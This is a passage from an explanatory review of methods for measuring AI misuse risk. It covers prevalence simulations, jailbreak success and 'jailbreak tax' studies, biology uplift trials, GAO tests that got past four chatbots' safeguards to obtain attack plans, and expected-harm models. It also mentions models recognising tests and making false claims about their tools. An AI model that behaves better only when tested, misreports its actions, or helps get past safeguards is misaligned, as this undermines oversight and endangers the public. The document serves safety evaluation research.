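The hard test and the simulation showed different changes from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. On sexual content, the failure rate fell slightly on the test, from 5.6 to 5.2 per cent, but rose in the simulation, from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies. On gore, the test's failure rate rose from 20 to 29 per cent, but OpenAI reports statistically significant changes in the simulation only for sexual content and mental health. OpenAI used a loose significance threshold and did not correct for the number of categories, so one of those two changes may well be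 due to chance. The simulation is still the better guide to what most users will see, though the gore test score matters more for people who seek out gore.

Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to notice that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It classified 99 to 100 per cent of traditional test transcripts as tests, but only 5.1 per cent of simulated conversations and 5.4 per cent of real ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its failure rate on traditional tests will be too low.

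Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, are harder to simulate. Each step may depend on files and websites that have since changed, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the damage that the researchers want to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model had little information, a model that had to pick the real transcript from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6 per cent of the time. When the imitating model had access to the original conversation, the code and past tool responses, this rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would give.

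OpenAI applied the simulation to more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra received about 53 per cent fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI cautions that this is not a direct measure of safety outside the company, because customers use the model differently.

### The same method with public conversations

Researchers outside a company can't sample its private logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share their chats in return for free access to OpenAI's models. They had newer models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of the conversations, graded the new replies in 19 categories, and compared the rates with those in real ChatGPT use.

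For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of roughly three on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but not to tell whether one model fails twice as often as another. Williams and colleagues found that they could use WildChat to identify the better of two models in about 64 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

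The rarer a failure is, the larger the sample needed to detect it. A failure with a true rate of 3 in 100,000 has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 replies, but one ten times rarer has only a 26 per cent chance.

Forecasts from WildChat were much worse in six categories linked to agents, such as false claims about tools and promises to keep working in the background, with errors about 37 times larger than in the other categories. This figure and the factor of three can't both be ordinary averages over the same data, because six errors of 37 or more among 19 categories would put the average above 12. Sheahan and Carroll describe the larger figure as a raw error, and a raw ratio can become very large when one of the samples contains almost no cases. The figure is good evidence that the agent-related forecasts were bad, but it doesn't reliably measure the size of their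 errors. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so they had little in common with an agent's long tasks.

Public data allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial scenarios to draw out serious misbehaviour. For those eleven, the WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models.

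If ordinary failures predict dangerous ones, this agreement is a strong argument for counting ordinary failures. But Petri's overall scores may depend mostly on ordinary failures, such as made-up facts and badly judged refusals, in which case the agreement would be no evidence about dangerous ones. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right.

### Two million conversations sorted by toxicity

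Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, used a far larger collection, of 2,224,629 conversations from six public sources. In 110,229 of them, or 5.0 per cent, the user's text scored as toxic on an automated scale. In 36,288 of those, or 33 per cent, the model's reply was toxic too. Creo and colleagues call these successful jailbreaks and the rest of the 110,229 unsuccessful ones. The successful ones make up 1.6 per cent of all conversations.

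Toxicity is a poor measure of attacks, so it would be misleading to quote these figures as an attempt rate of 5.0 per cent and a success rate of 33 per cent. Someone who swears at a chatbot over a spreadsheet error is not trying to get past its safeguards. If a moderator pastes in an abusive comment and asks what is wrong with it, and the reply quotes the comment, the exchange could count as a successful jailbreak. A polite request for help with a poison would probably count as normal, even if the model calmly gave correct instructions.

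Creo and colleagues define a jailbreak by what the model produces, whatever the user intended, because intent is hard to measure in such data. But an attempt rate depends on intent. Scoring errors could also inflate the attempt rate. If the software wrongly flagged 2 per cent of harmless user text, those errors alone would account for about four in ten of the supposed attempts.

The 1.6 per cent isn't a reliable estimate of prevalence either. Conversations in which only the model was toxic went into the normal group, and the collection is not a sample of ordinary use. Two sources came from DEF CON, a hacker convention, and a third from a website that encouraged people to share their wildest ChatGPT conversations. Together they supplied 7.6 per cent of the total. Most of the exchanges the researchers inspected from these sources were not jailbreak attempts, but a different mix of sources could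 easily have changed the 5.0 per cent.

The same problem affects their main conclusion. They found that jailbreaks were hardly more complex than normal conversations and inferred that human attackers rarely get beyond a certain level of sophistication. But a toxicity filter may mostly pick out ordinary rude conversations, which would be about as complex as any others. Their trend over time is more informative, because a constant bias in the scoring would affect every month alike. In the WildChat part of the data, users' toxicity stayed about level, while the models' toxicity dropped in June 2023 and mostly stayed down. Creo and colleagues attribute the drop to updates to the models.

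The harm rate is missing because the researchers did not assess whether any of the 36,288 toxic replies gave someone usable help. A reply full of insults counts as a successful jailbreak even though it doesn't help anyone make a weapon, so the data can't be used to estimate how many people came closer to causing serious harm.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A random sample may contain no examples of a rare failure, but it can still help show how close the model came to one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how often a model would fail if it answered each request many times. They then used the ten requests with the highest failure rates in a sample to predict the highest failure rate of any request in a much larger sample.

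Suppose a developer tests 1,000 requests. The tenth most failure-prone has a 1 in 100 million (10^−8) chance of causing a failure, and the most failure-prone has a 1 in 10,000 (10^−4) chance. The exponent halves as requests become ten times rarer. If the pattern continues, the most failure-prone of 10,000 requests will have a chance of about 1 per cent (10^−2), and the most failure-prone of 100,000 about 10 per cent. Sampling one reply to each of the original 1,000 requests would almost certainly have revealed no failure.

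In general, Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

log(1/*n*) = *aψ* + *b*, where *ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

Here *p* is the failure probability that only 1 request in *n* reaches, and *a* and *b* are constants estimated from the sample. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values, gives reasons to expect such a line for many kinds of data but does not guarantee one. With only ten points, an unusual sample can change the line's slope.

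They tested the method on requests, written by another model, for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with complete answers, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would work more than half the time in 75 per cent of cases.

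They also calculated the chance of at least one failure across many requests, which can be high even when each request is unlikely to cause one. A failure can therefore have a very low prevalence and a company should still expect it to happen.

The method assumes that future requests will resemble the sample. Jones and colleagues tested it on deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the sample, while popular services handle billions of requests a day. They did not study attackers who adapt to the model. Someone who invents a universal jailbreak may send a kind of request that was not in the sample, and the line fitted to the old requests would not predict this.

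### The rare attacker

The main objection to judging safety by prevalence is that attackers hardly affect prevalence. The invented chatbot in the worked example had 100 million conversations a day, and attacks caused all 500 of its daily failures. A random sample of a million conversations would contain about five failures. If the safeguards weakened enough to double the success rate, the next sample would contain about ten, but that rise could easily be chance. Only one such sample in 200 would include a case of usable help.

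OpenAI says that the method can't be expected to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, which is roughly how rare the invented chatbot's failures are. A larger sample would solve only part of the problem, because the simulation replays messages that people wrote to an older model and can't include attacks they will invent for the new one. It also regenerates a single reply, while an attacker may change approach after every refusal. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, business accounts, API access and users who don't allow OpenAI to train on their data. A cautious attacker could choose any of these routes, and some attacks leave no visible trace in any record. The number of attempts can also jump after an attack method spreads.

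Prevalence also gives every failure in a category the same weight. If a company combined all failures into a single rate, a fall in common minor ones could therefore hide a rise in rare serious ones. None of the 20 categories in the GPT-5.4 study was specifically for biological weapons, chemical weapons or hacking, although the two for wrongdoing could include such cases.

OpenAI built the simulation to measure common failures and calls it "a complement to, not a replacement for" red-teaming and other tests aimed at rare dangers. The objection therefore refutes the claim that a low prevalence proves a model can withstand attack, but it is no reason to stop measuring prevalence. Red teams also miss some failures. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1 without anyone attacking the model, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it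 before release.

They suggest extending the method to rarer failures by sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the imbalance. If the invented chatbot's company could recognise attacks, it might simulate replies to 10,000 of them and see about 500 failures. It would then multiply the 5 per cent success rate by the attempt rate of 1 in 10,000 to get the prevalence of 1 in 200,000. An ordinary random sample would need 100 million conversations to contain as many failures. The company would still miss any attack it failed to recognise, and old conversations would contain no attacks that depend on abilities only the new model has.

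## The view that only failures giving real help to an attacker matter

The success rate and the prevalence both count a vague paragraph about explosives and a set of working instructions as one failure each. People who judge safety by the harm rate think only the working instructions matter. An attacker who gets past the safeguards gains nothing if the answer is wrong, too vague to act on, or no better than what they could find in a library.

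On this view, the invented chatbot in the worked example has one failure that matters every two days, rather than 500 a day. The danger would double if its company released a more capable model whose forbidden answers were usable twice as often, even if the success rate stayed at 5 per cent.

The argument suits weapons and hacking, where the damage depends on what the user can do with the answer, but not failures in which the output itself does the harm. For example, a model that encourages a distressed user to hurt themselves gives no help to an attacker, so the failure would not be counted in the harm rate.

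### Empty jailbreaks

In 2024, researchers who invented jailbreaks often reported success rates near 100 per cent. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argued that many of these figures were exaggerated because there was no standard test. They wrote a set of forbidden requests that a model can satisfy only with specific, harmful information, and built an automated grader that scores how much useful information an answer contains. The grader matched human judgements more closely than earlier scoring methods, which greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked.

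Lax scoring was only part of the explanation. Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training tended to make the model less capable. An attacker could get the model to comply but receive a worse answer than it would normally give.

When the subject is a weapon, a grader using this method can tell whether instructions are specific and convincing, but it takes an expert to tell whether they would work. Even an expert can't tell how much the jailbreak reduced the quality of an answer without seeing what the same model would have written with no safeguards.

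### The jailbreak tax

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by using harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse questions about mathematics or biology, bypassed the refusals with eight existing jailbreaks, and checked the answers against the key. They compared the resulting scores with those of the same models before the refusals were added.

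They induced the refusals in three ways:

- They gave the model a standing instruction not to answer questions on the topic. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, then refused 99.6 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems.
- They trained the model on examples of refusals, after which it refused 95.5 per cent.
- They reworded the problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, so that a model's own safeguards would react. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8 per cent of these.

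Strange wording might confuse a model even without a jailbreak. The researchers therefore wrote a version of each reworded problem about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems that the model could solve in that form.

They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of accuracy that the jailbreak costs:

tax = (*A*₀ − *A*ⱼ) / *A*₀

Here *A*₀ is the model's accuracy when there are no refusals to overcome, and *A*ⱼ is its accuracy on only the questions it answered when jailbroken. Excluding refused questions keeps answer quality separate from the success rate, just as the harm rate covers only attempts that led to a failure.

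Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9 per cent of the school problems. The most damaging jailbreak reduced that accuracy by 91 per cent, to about 8 per cent of answers correct. The largest reduction in the whole study was 92 per cent. Some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, however, so the model had kept its ability to solve the problems while refusing to answer them. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, at least two jailbreaks got an answer more than 99 per cent of the time, and the largest loss of accuracy was 26 per cent.

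The percentages aren't comparable between subjects. The biology questions offered four choices, and Llama 3.1 70B originally got 79.2 per cent right. A model reduced to guessing would still get 25 per cent right, so its tax would be only 68 per cent. In maths, the tax can approach 100 per cent for a model that has lost all its ability.

Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a jailbreak succeeded and how much it reduced the model's accuracy. Suppose one jailbreak gets an answer 99 per cent of the time but only 8 per cent of its answers are right, while another gets an answer 20 per cent of the time and 90 per cent of its answers are right. A hundred attempts yield about 8 correct answers with the first and 18 with the second, so ranking them by success rate would put the less useful one first.

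A low jailbreak tax doesn't by itself imply a high harm rate. It shows that the attacker is getting answers about as good as the model can produce, but if those answers contain only what is in textbooks, they may still be no help.

### Stronger models and better attacks

If every jailbreak made a model's answers less accurate, developers could treat that loss as an extra layer of protection. Nikolić and colleagues found some support for this, because the loss was about as large in the biggest Llama 3.1 model as in smaller ones. In 2026, Anthropic's researchers reached the opposite conclusion about their own models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports tests of 28 jailbreaks on five sets of harmless biology questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the models, lost 33.1 per cent of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7 per cent at maximum reasoning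 effort.

Even with that loss, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 beat Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five sets. An attacker would do better to jailbreak the stronger model than to use the weaker one without a jailbreak. The remaining ability therefore matters more than the percentage lost.

The studies may disagree about model size for several reasons. The Llama models were fairly similar to begin with, scoring between 69.5 and 82.8 per cent on biology, so a trend may have been hard to see. Most of the jailbreaks in the Anthropic study came from people who had attacked real safeguards, and many disguised the request so heavily that only stronger models could work out what the question was. The Anthropic team also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker might. The Claude models would have answered the questions without a jailbreak, whereas Nikolić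 and colleagues had first made their models refuse. If overcoming a refusal itself damages the answer, the Anthropic figures are too low.

The 7.7 per cent is an average over all the jailbreaks, and most of them no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers. Attackers will use the ones that do. The researchers sent 25 harmful biology requests through each jailbreak to see how many the classifier let through. Multiplying that share by the accuracy the jailbreak preserves gives a rough idea of its value to an attacker:

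| Jailbreak | Requests not blocked | Accuracy kept | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 92–100% | over 95% | 87–100% |
| Closest rival, on two of three models | 84% | 86–90% | 72–76% |
| Heavily disguised requests | 52–92% | about 67% | 35–62% |

The products are upper estimates, because the model may still refuse a request that the classifier lets through. They also combine results from harmful requests with results from harmless questions. But the order of the attacks is clear, and the best one ranks first on both evading the classifier and preserving accuracy. The researchers also found no trade-off within that attack, since the versions that evaded the classifier most often preserved just as much accuracy as the others.

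Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on harder tasks. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8 per cent on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0 per cent on those that mainly needed recall. In a preliminary test on a long agentic biology task, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40 per cent on average. But OpenAI's best jailbreak for GPT-5.6 hardly reduced the model's performance on long hacking tasks. Most of the gap may be because the 40 per cent is an average over several jailbreaks, while OpenAI's jailbreak was the best found in a huge search.

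The Anthropic researchers recommend that safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough to release, not rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. The advice is sound, even though they studied only one company's models. A casual user who copies an old jailbreak may well get a poor answer, but a safety case has to cover an attacker who picks the most effective jailbreak.

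### Trials with people

A correct answer helps only someone who can use it, and the direct way to test whether people can is to give them the model and a task. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Participants had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025 to complete tasks that model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The group with AI used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with the safety classifiers switched off.

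Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters to AI multiplying them by about two and a half.

The trial was too small to narrow this down, because far fewer people succeeded than expected. Experts and experienced forecasters in a companion survey had predicted completion rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. "No significant difference" is an accurate report of the main result, but the trial can't support the stronger claim that AI doesn't help.

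Other results from the same trial suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing and maintaining human cells, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

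The models were least useful where the details had to be exactly right. In the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials, and a novice would struggle to notice the errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video can show handwork done well.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found far more uplift when the work was done on a computer. They gave novices eight sets of written and programming tasks relevant to biological weapons, some lasting up to 13 hours, and reported that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts without it, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

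The 4.16 figure calls for some caution because the same study reports that the largest gain on any one set was about fourfold, and an average can't be larger than its largest part. The figures would be consistent if 4.16 were a ratio of odds. Someone who goes from 20 to 50 per cent correct is 2.5 times as accurate, but their odds of being right have quadrupled. The sample was also small. Ten people did all the written tasks, alternating between using AI and working without it, and 47 others typically did one programming task each.

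Both trials used AI models of about the same age, so their results probably differ mostly because the tasks did. AI seems to have helped novices much more with knowledge and planning than with laboratory work. The threat from a biological weapon depends on both, and a fourfold gain in planning adds little to it if almost everybody fails in the laboratory. All the work of a cyberattack happens on a computer, so the written tasks may be a better guide to how much AI helps the attacker.

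Safeguards did little to hinder people in the written tasks. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm.

### Why uplift is not yet a harm rate

A trial measures how much better people do with AI, while the harm rate is a share of failures, so it is hard to convert one into the other. Participants in the laboratory trial sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 900 each over the 39 sessions. If AI had enabled three more people in every hundred to finish, the whole hundred would have sent about 90,000 prompts. That is one extra success per 30,000 prompts, but no single prompt would have produced a success on its own.

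The harm rate works best when a single answer supplies what an attacker was missing. When help accumulates over weeks, it makes more sense to measure what share of the *users* who get past the safeguards end up with a usable result. To multiply that share by an attempt rate, a company also has to count attempts by user.

### GAO's covert tests

In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, released results that seemed to suggest jailbroken chatbots can be of considerable use to an attacker, whereas the laboratory trial might suggest their use is limited. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes covert tests from that spring on the four most used chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Investigators asked two of them for help with a bombing and two for help with an attack on the electrical grid. Each chatbot at some point refused,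 removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators got past the safeguards of all four with common methods and obtained an attack plan from each in under 12 hours.

GAO checked the quality of its results more thoroughly than most red teams do. It used research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander at a big-city fire department, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). It concluded that all four plans contained enough information to plan and carry out an attack. The plans were therefore not empty in the sense of StrongREJECT, and they count against the assumption that jailbroken chatbots produce only nonsense.

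The tests are a much weaker measure of the success rate. GAO tested each chatbot once, and even if such a test worked only half the time, all four would succeed one time in sixteen. The result also comes close to a break rate, because each test included many prompts. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one company, whose chatbot had received more than 300 prompts, told GAO that a third of the responses were harmless answers, a third were refusals and a third were redirections to something safer. Kevin Walsh, who led the work at GAO, replied, "We got the nefarious information that we were after."

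GAO obtained an attack plan even though those three thirds leave almost no room for harmful answers. The fractions are rounded, so they could be missing a few harmful answers. The investigators may also have assembled part of the plan from answers that each looked harmless. In that case, a company that grades answers separately would find hardly any failures in a conversation that ended in usable help, and its harm rate would omit the most important kind of failure.

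The tests don't measure the attempt rate, because the only attackers were GAO's own investigators. They also don't measure uplift. GAO acknowledges that the information "wasn't new" but says the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. This claim of uplift is plausible, but all four tests used AI, and without a team doing the same job with a search engine, nobody can say how much time the chatbots saved. A quick plan greatly helps an attacker whose main obstacle is planning, but one who can't obtain or assemble the materials may gain nothing from it.

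FedScoop reported that Anthropic objected to the comparison between the models. GAO gave some chatbots one scenario and the rest another, and tested each chatbot only once, so its results can't show which chatbot is safest.

### The choice of baseline

Uplift is measured against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide whether a safeguard failure counts as real help. Suppose a novice has a 1 per cent chance of completing some dangerous project with a search engine, a 3 per cent chance with an open-weight model, and a 4 per cent chance with a jailbroken new model. The new model quadruples the novice's chance compared with the search engine, but raises it by a third compared with the open-weight model.

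Both comparisons are correct, but they suit different purposes. A company that wants to know what its own release would change should compare it with the best alternative attackers already have. A government that wants to know how many more attacks to prepare for should compare the world as it is with a world without AI. If every company measures itself only against its competitors, each can truthfully report a small uplift while the novice's chance rises from 1 per cent to 4 per cent.

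The trials by Hong and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues both used the internet without AI as their baseline, so they had to keep the control groups away from the AI summaries that search engines now put above their results. This baseline is good for measuring AI's total contribution, but it no longer describes what an ordinary person would use instead of a jailbroken model. A trial that compared a new model with last year's would be closer to that situation and would probably find a smaller difference.

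The user's skill matters as much as the alternatives. In the written tasks, AI models working alone often scored higher than novices working with them, so some novices would have done better to submit the model's answer unchanged. The measured uplift was therefore smaller than the models could have provided. In the laboratory, people who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less. Skilled users may gain more than novices because they recognise bad advice and ask better questions, or less because they already know most of what the model can tell them, and trials with novices can't show which. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

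### Cost and ageing

Measuring uplift is slow and expensive. Participants in the laboratory trial attended an average of 37 sessions each, more than 22,000 paid hours in total, and the main result was still inconclusive. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6 per cent completion rate. An automated red team, by contrast, can produce a new success rate for every version of a model.

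Researchers also can't ask volunteers to build a real weapon, so they substitute safer tasks and leave out stages. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. A novice who succeeded in the trial might well fail outside it.

The models used in a trial are old by the time it is published. Participants in both trials had access to models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which their developers have since replaced several times. A better model could overturn a finding of little uplift, but a finding of large uplift is more likely to hold because newer models will seldom have less knowledge of biology.

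The laboratory trial ran without classifiers, so better classifiers since then don't change what it shows about people who have already got past them. The results of GAO's tests, however, depended on the safeguards of spring 2026, and all four companies say they have improved their products since. If they are right, the same investigators would now need more time or better methods to get through. But the newer models might also give them better plans once they did.

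## The view that the rates should be multiplied into expected harm

None of the three rates measures damage. A model that is easy to jailbreak may do little harm if few people want to misuse it or its answers are poor, while one that is hard to jailbreak may do a great deal if thousands of people keep attacking it and one success could kill many. People who judge safety by expected harm therefore multiply the number of attempts by their chance of success and by the damage each success does, then subtract the damage that would have happened without the model.

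Expected harm also makes it possible to compare very different precautions. A better classifier makes attackers less likely to succeed, while faster repair of hospital computers makes a successful attack less harmful without changing any of the three rates.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue for such calculations in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. They see a model's capabilities as a source of risk rather than a risk in themselves, because the harm also depends on who attacks and how well the targets defend themselves. Companies' safety rules still refer mostly to capabilities. A practical reason, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), is that capabilities are easier to evaluate than risk.

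Expected-harm models usually count whole operations, such as a ransomware attack or a months-long effort to build a weapon. One operation can include hundreds of attempts to get past a model's safeguards, so the operation's chance of success differs from the success rate in a red-team test.

### How safeguards reduce risk by costing time

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe an imaginary company whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The company counts only harmful projects on which a novice spends more than two weeks, because it assumes shorter ones would fail.

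The company starts by measuring how long it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts write harmful requests that represent the help such a project would need, and a red team tries to get them answered. Each answer gets a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Each tester's results form a curve that relates the time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

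Account bans would interrupt this test, so the company lets testers continue and adds a time penalty whenever it would have banned them. A separate team works out the size of the penalty by trying to get around the company's identity checks. The company then combines the curves and extends them to estimate *E*(*r*), the total time an attacker would need to get past the safeguards for *r* requests.

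Experts on the threat supply the other inputs:

- *a* is the number of harmful projects per year.
- *D* is the average damage per successful project.
- *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to invest, as a probability density over the time *t*.
- *p*(*t*) is the chance that a project succeeds if someone invests time *t*. It has one version for a world without the model (*p*_none) and another for the model without safeguards (*p*_pre).

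The expected damage per year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The integral is the average chance of success among everyone who tries, allowing for the different amounts of time they spend. Multiplying it by *a* gives the expected number of successes per year, and multiplying that by *D* gives the expected damage.

Safeguards enter the calculation by adding time. If a novice makes *Q* requests per day, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days without safeguards and *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with them. The chance of success with the safeguarded model, *p*_post, therefore satisfies

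*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*)

Suppose a project needs 60 days of work with an unprotected model, and safeguards add 30 days of jailbreaking. Someone who works for 90 days then has the same chance of success as they would have had after 60 days without safeguards. Anyone who gives up after 60 days has made less progress than they otherwise would have.

Uplift is the difference between the risk with the safeguarded model and the risk with no model:

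*U* = *R*_post − *R*_none

The published formula for *R*_none contains an error. It uses *p*_pre, the curve for the model without safeguards, although the definitions above it call for *p*_none. The intended form is

*R*_none = *aD* ∫ *p*_none(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

As printed, the formula gives uplift as the risk with safeguards minus the risk without them. Safeguards only add time, so this difference could never be positive, and every model would appear safe.

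This approach also helps interpret the hours that AISI reports. If a novice could break GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, as AISI's experts did, and the jailbreak kept working, *E*(*r*) would be six hours however many requests they made. That is almost nothing to someone planning to spend months. The safeguards would delay them much longer if the company kept banning their accounts or fixing the jailbreak.

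Clymer and colleagues make several simplifying assumptions, including that the number of projects is fixed and that a model affects risk only by changing how long a project takes. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but they believe a company can choose cautious versions. For example, the imaginary company hires testers who are more skilled than the novices and lets them start with the easiest requests.

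### An example with invented numbers

Suppose people start 100 harmful projects a year and each success does $100 million of damage. The safeguards double the time needed to reach any given chance of success, so eight months with safeguards achieve as much as four without. One month without safeguards is too short to succeed.

| Time invested | Share of projects | Success with no model | Success with model, no safeguards | Success with model and safeguards |
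|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 70% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 months | 20% | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 8 months | 10% | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Average chance of success | | 0.3% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Expected damage per year | | $30 million | $250 million | $60 million |

The average in the last column, for example, is 0.7 × 0% + 0.2 × 1% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.6%. The uplift is $60 million minus $30 million, or $30 million a year. Without safeguards, the uplift would be $220 million, so the safeguards remove about 86% of it. The misprinted formula would give an uplift of minus $190 million.

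If the safeguards quadrupled the time instead, the expected damage with the model would be $10 million, less than the $30 million without it. By this calculation, the model would prevent harm by wasting attackers' time. Real attackers would probably stop using a model that slowed them down, so treating a negative uplift as zero is safer.

The imaginary company releases its model only if the estimated uplift is below a limit it has set. It keeps testing after release, and if a new attack pushes the estimate towards the limit, it has a month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues tested this timetable by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, but they note that it suits only slow projects. If someone could cause serious harm with a few requests over a few days, the company would respond too late.

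### Nine models of cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues, whose lead author works at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, applied the same idea to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They multiplied four factors:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attacks per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

To estimate the chance of success, they divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so they multiplied the steps' chances of success, each conditional on the previous step succeeding. They first estimated all four factors, mostly from past incidents and published statistics, for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help.

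They then needed to know how AI would change the factors. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to consider one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. The experts estimated the value each factor would take if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular test task. Each expert made about 50 estimates and revised them after a group discussion. Because this was slow and expensive, Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts for the other eight scenarios.

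In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. No single factor accounted for most of the change in every scenario, which supports looking at all four. But this evidence consists largely of one language model's judgements.

The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where expected damage fell. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder the attackers. They also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those for the world without AI, which lowered the averages. The decreases may therefore be partly an artefact of this difference, and are weak evidence that AI hinders these attackers.

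The nine human experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, their attacks per year and the damage per attack than about the probabilities of success. Disagreement about those three quantities grew as the experts considered more capable AI, while disagreement about the probabilities stayed about the same.

Part of the reason may be that a probability can't exceed 1. If a step already succeeds half the time, AI can at most double its chance of success, but it could multiply the number of attackers by ten or more. The limit matters less when probabilities are very small. If two experts put the chance of a successful biological attack at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, their estimates of expected harm would differ a hundredfold.

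The simulated experts followed the same pattern when Murray and colleagues compared them with human experts on the shared scenario. Their probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human estimates on average, but their quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. In some cases, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times those of the simulated experts. If the human experts are closer to the truth, the results for the other eight scenarios may be much too low.

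Better tests of safeguards would not settle these disagreements, because red teams don't measure how many criminals there are or how much damage they do. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out of their calculation and assumed that attackers have full access to the AI system's abilities, since determined attackers can usually jailbreak a model or use one without effective safeguards. They suggest that, as safeguards improve, the calculation should include a fifth factor, the chance that an attacker gets this access.

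### One equation for several companies

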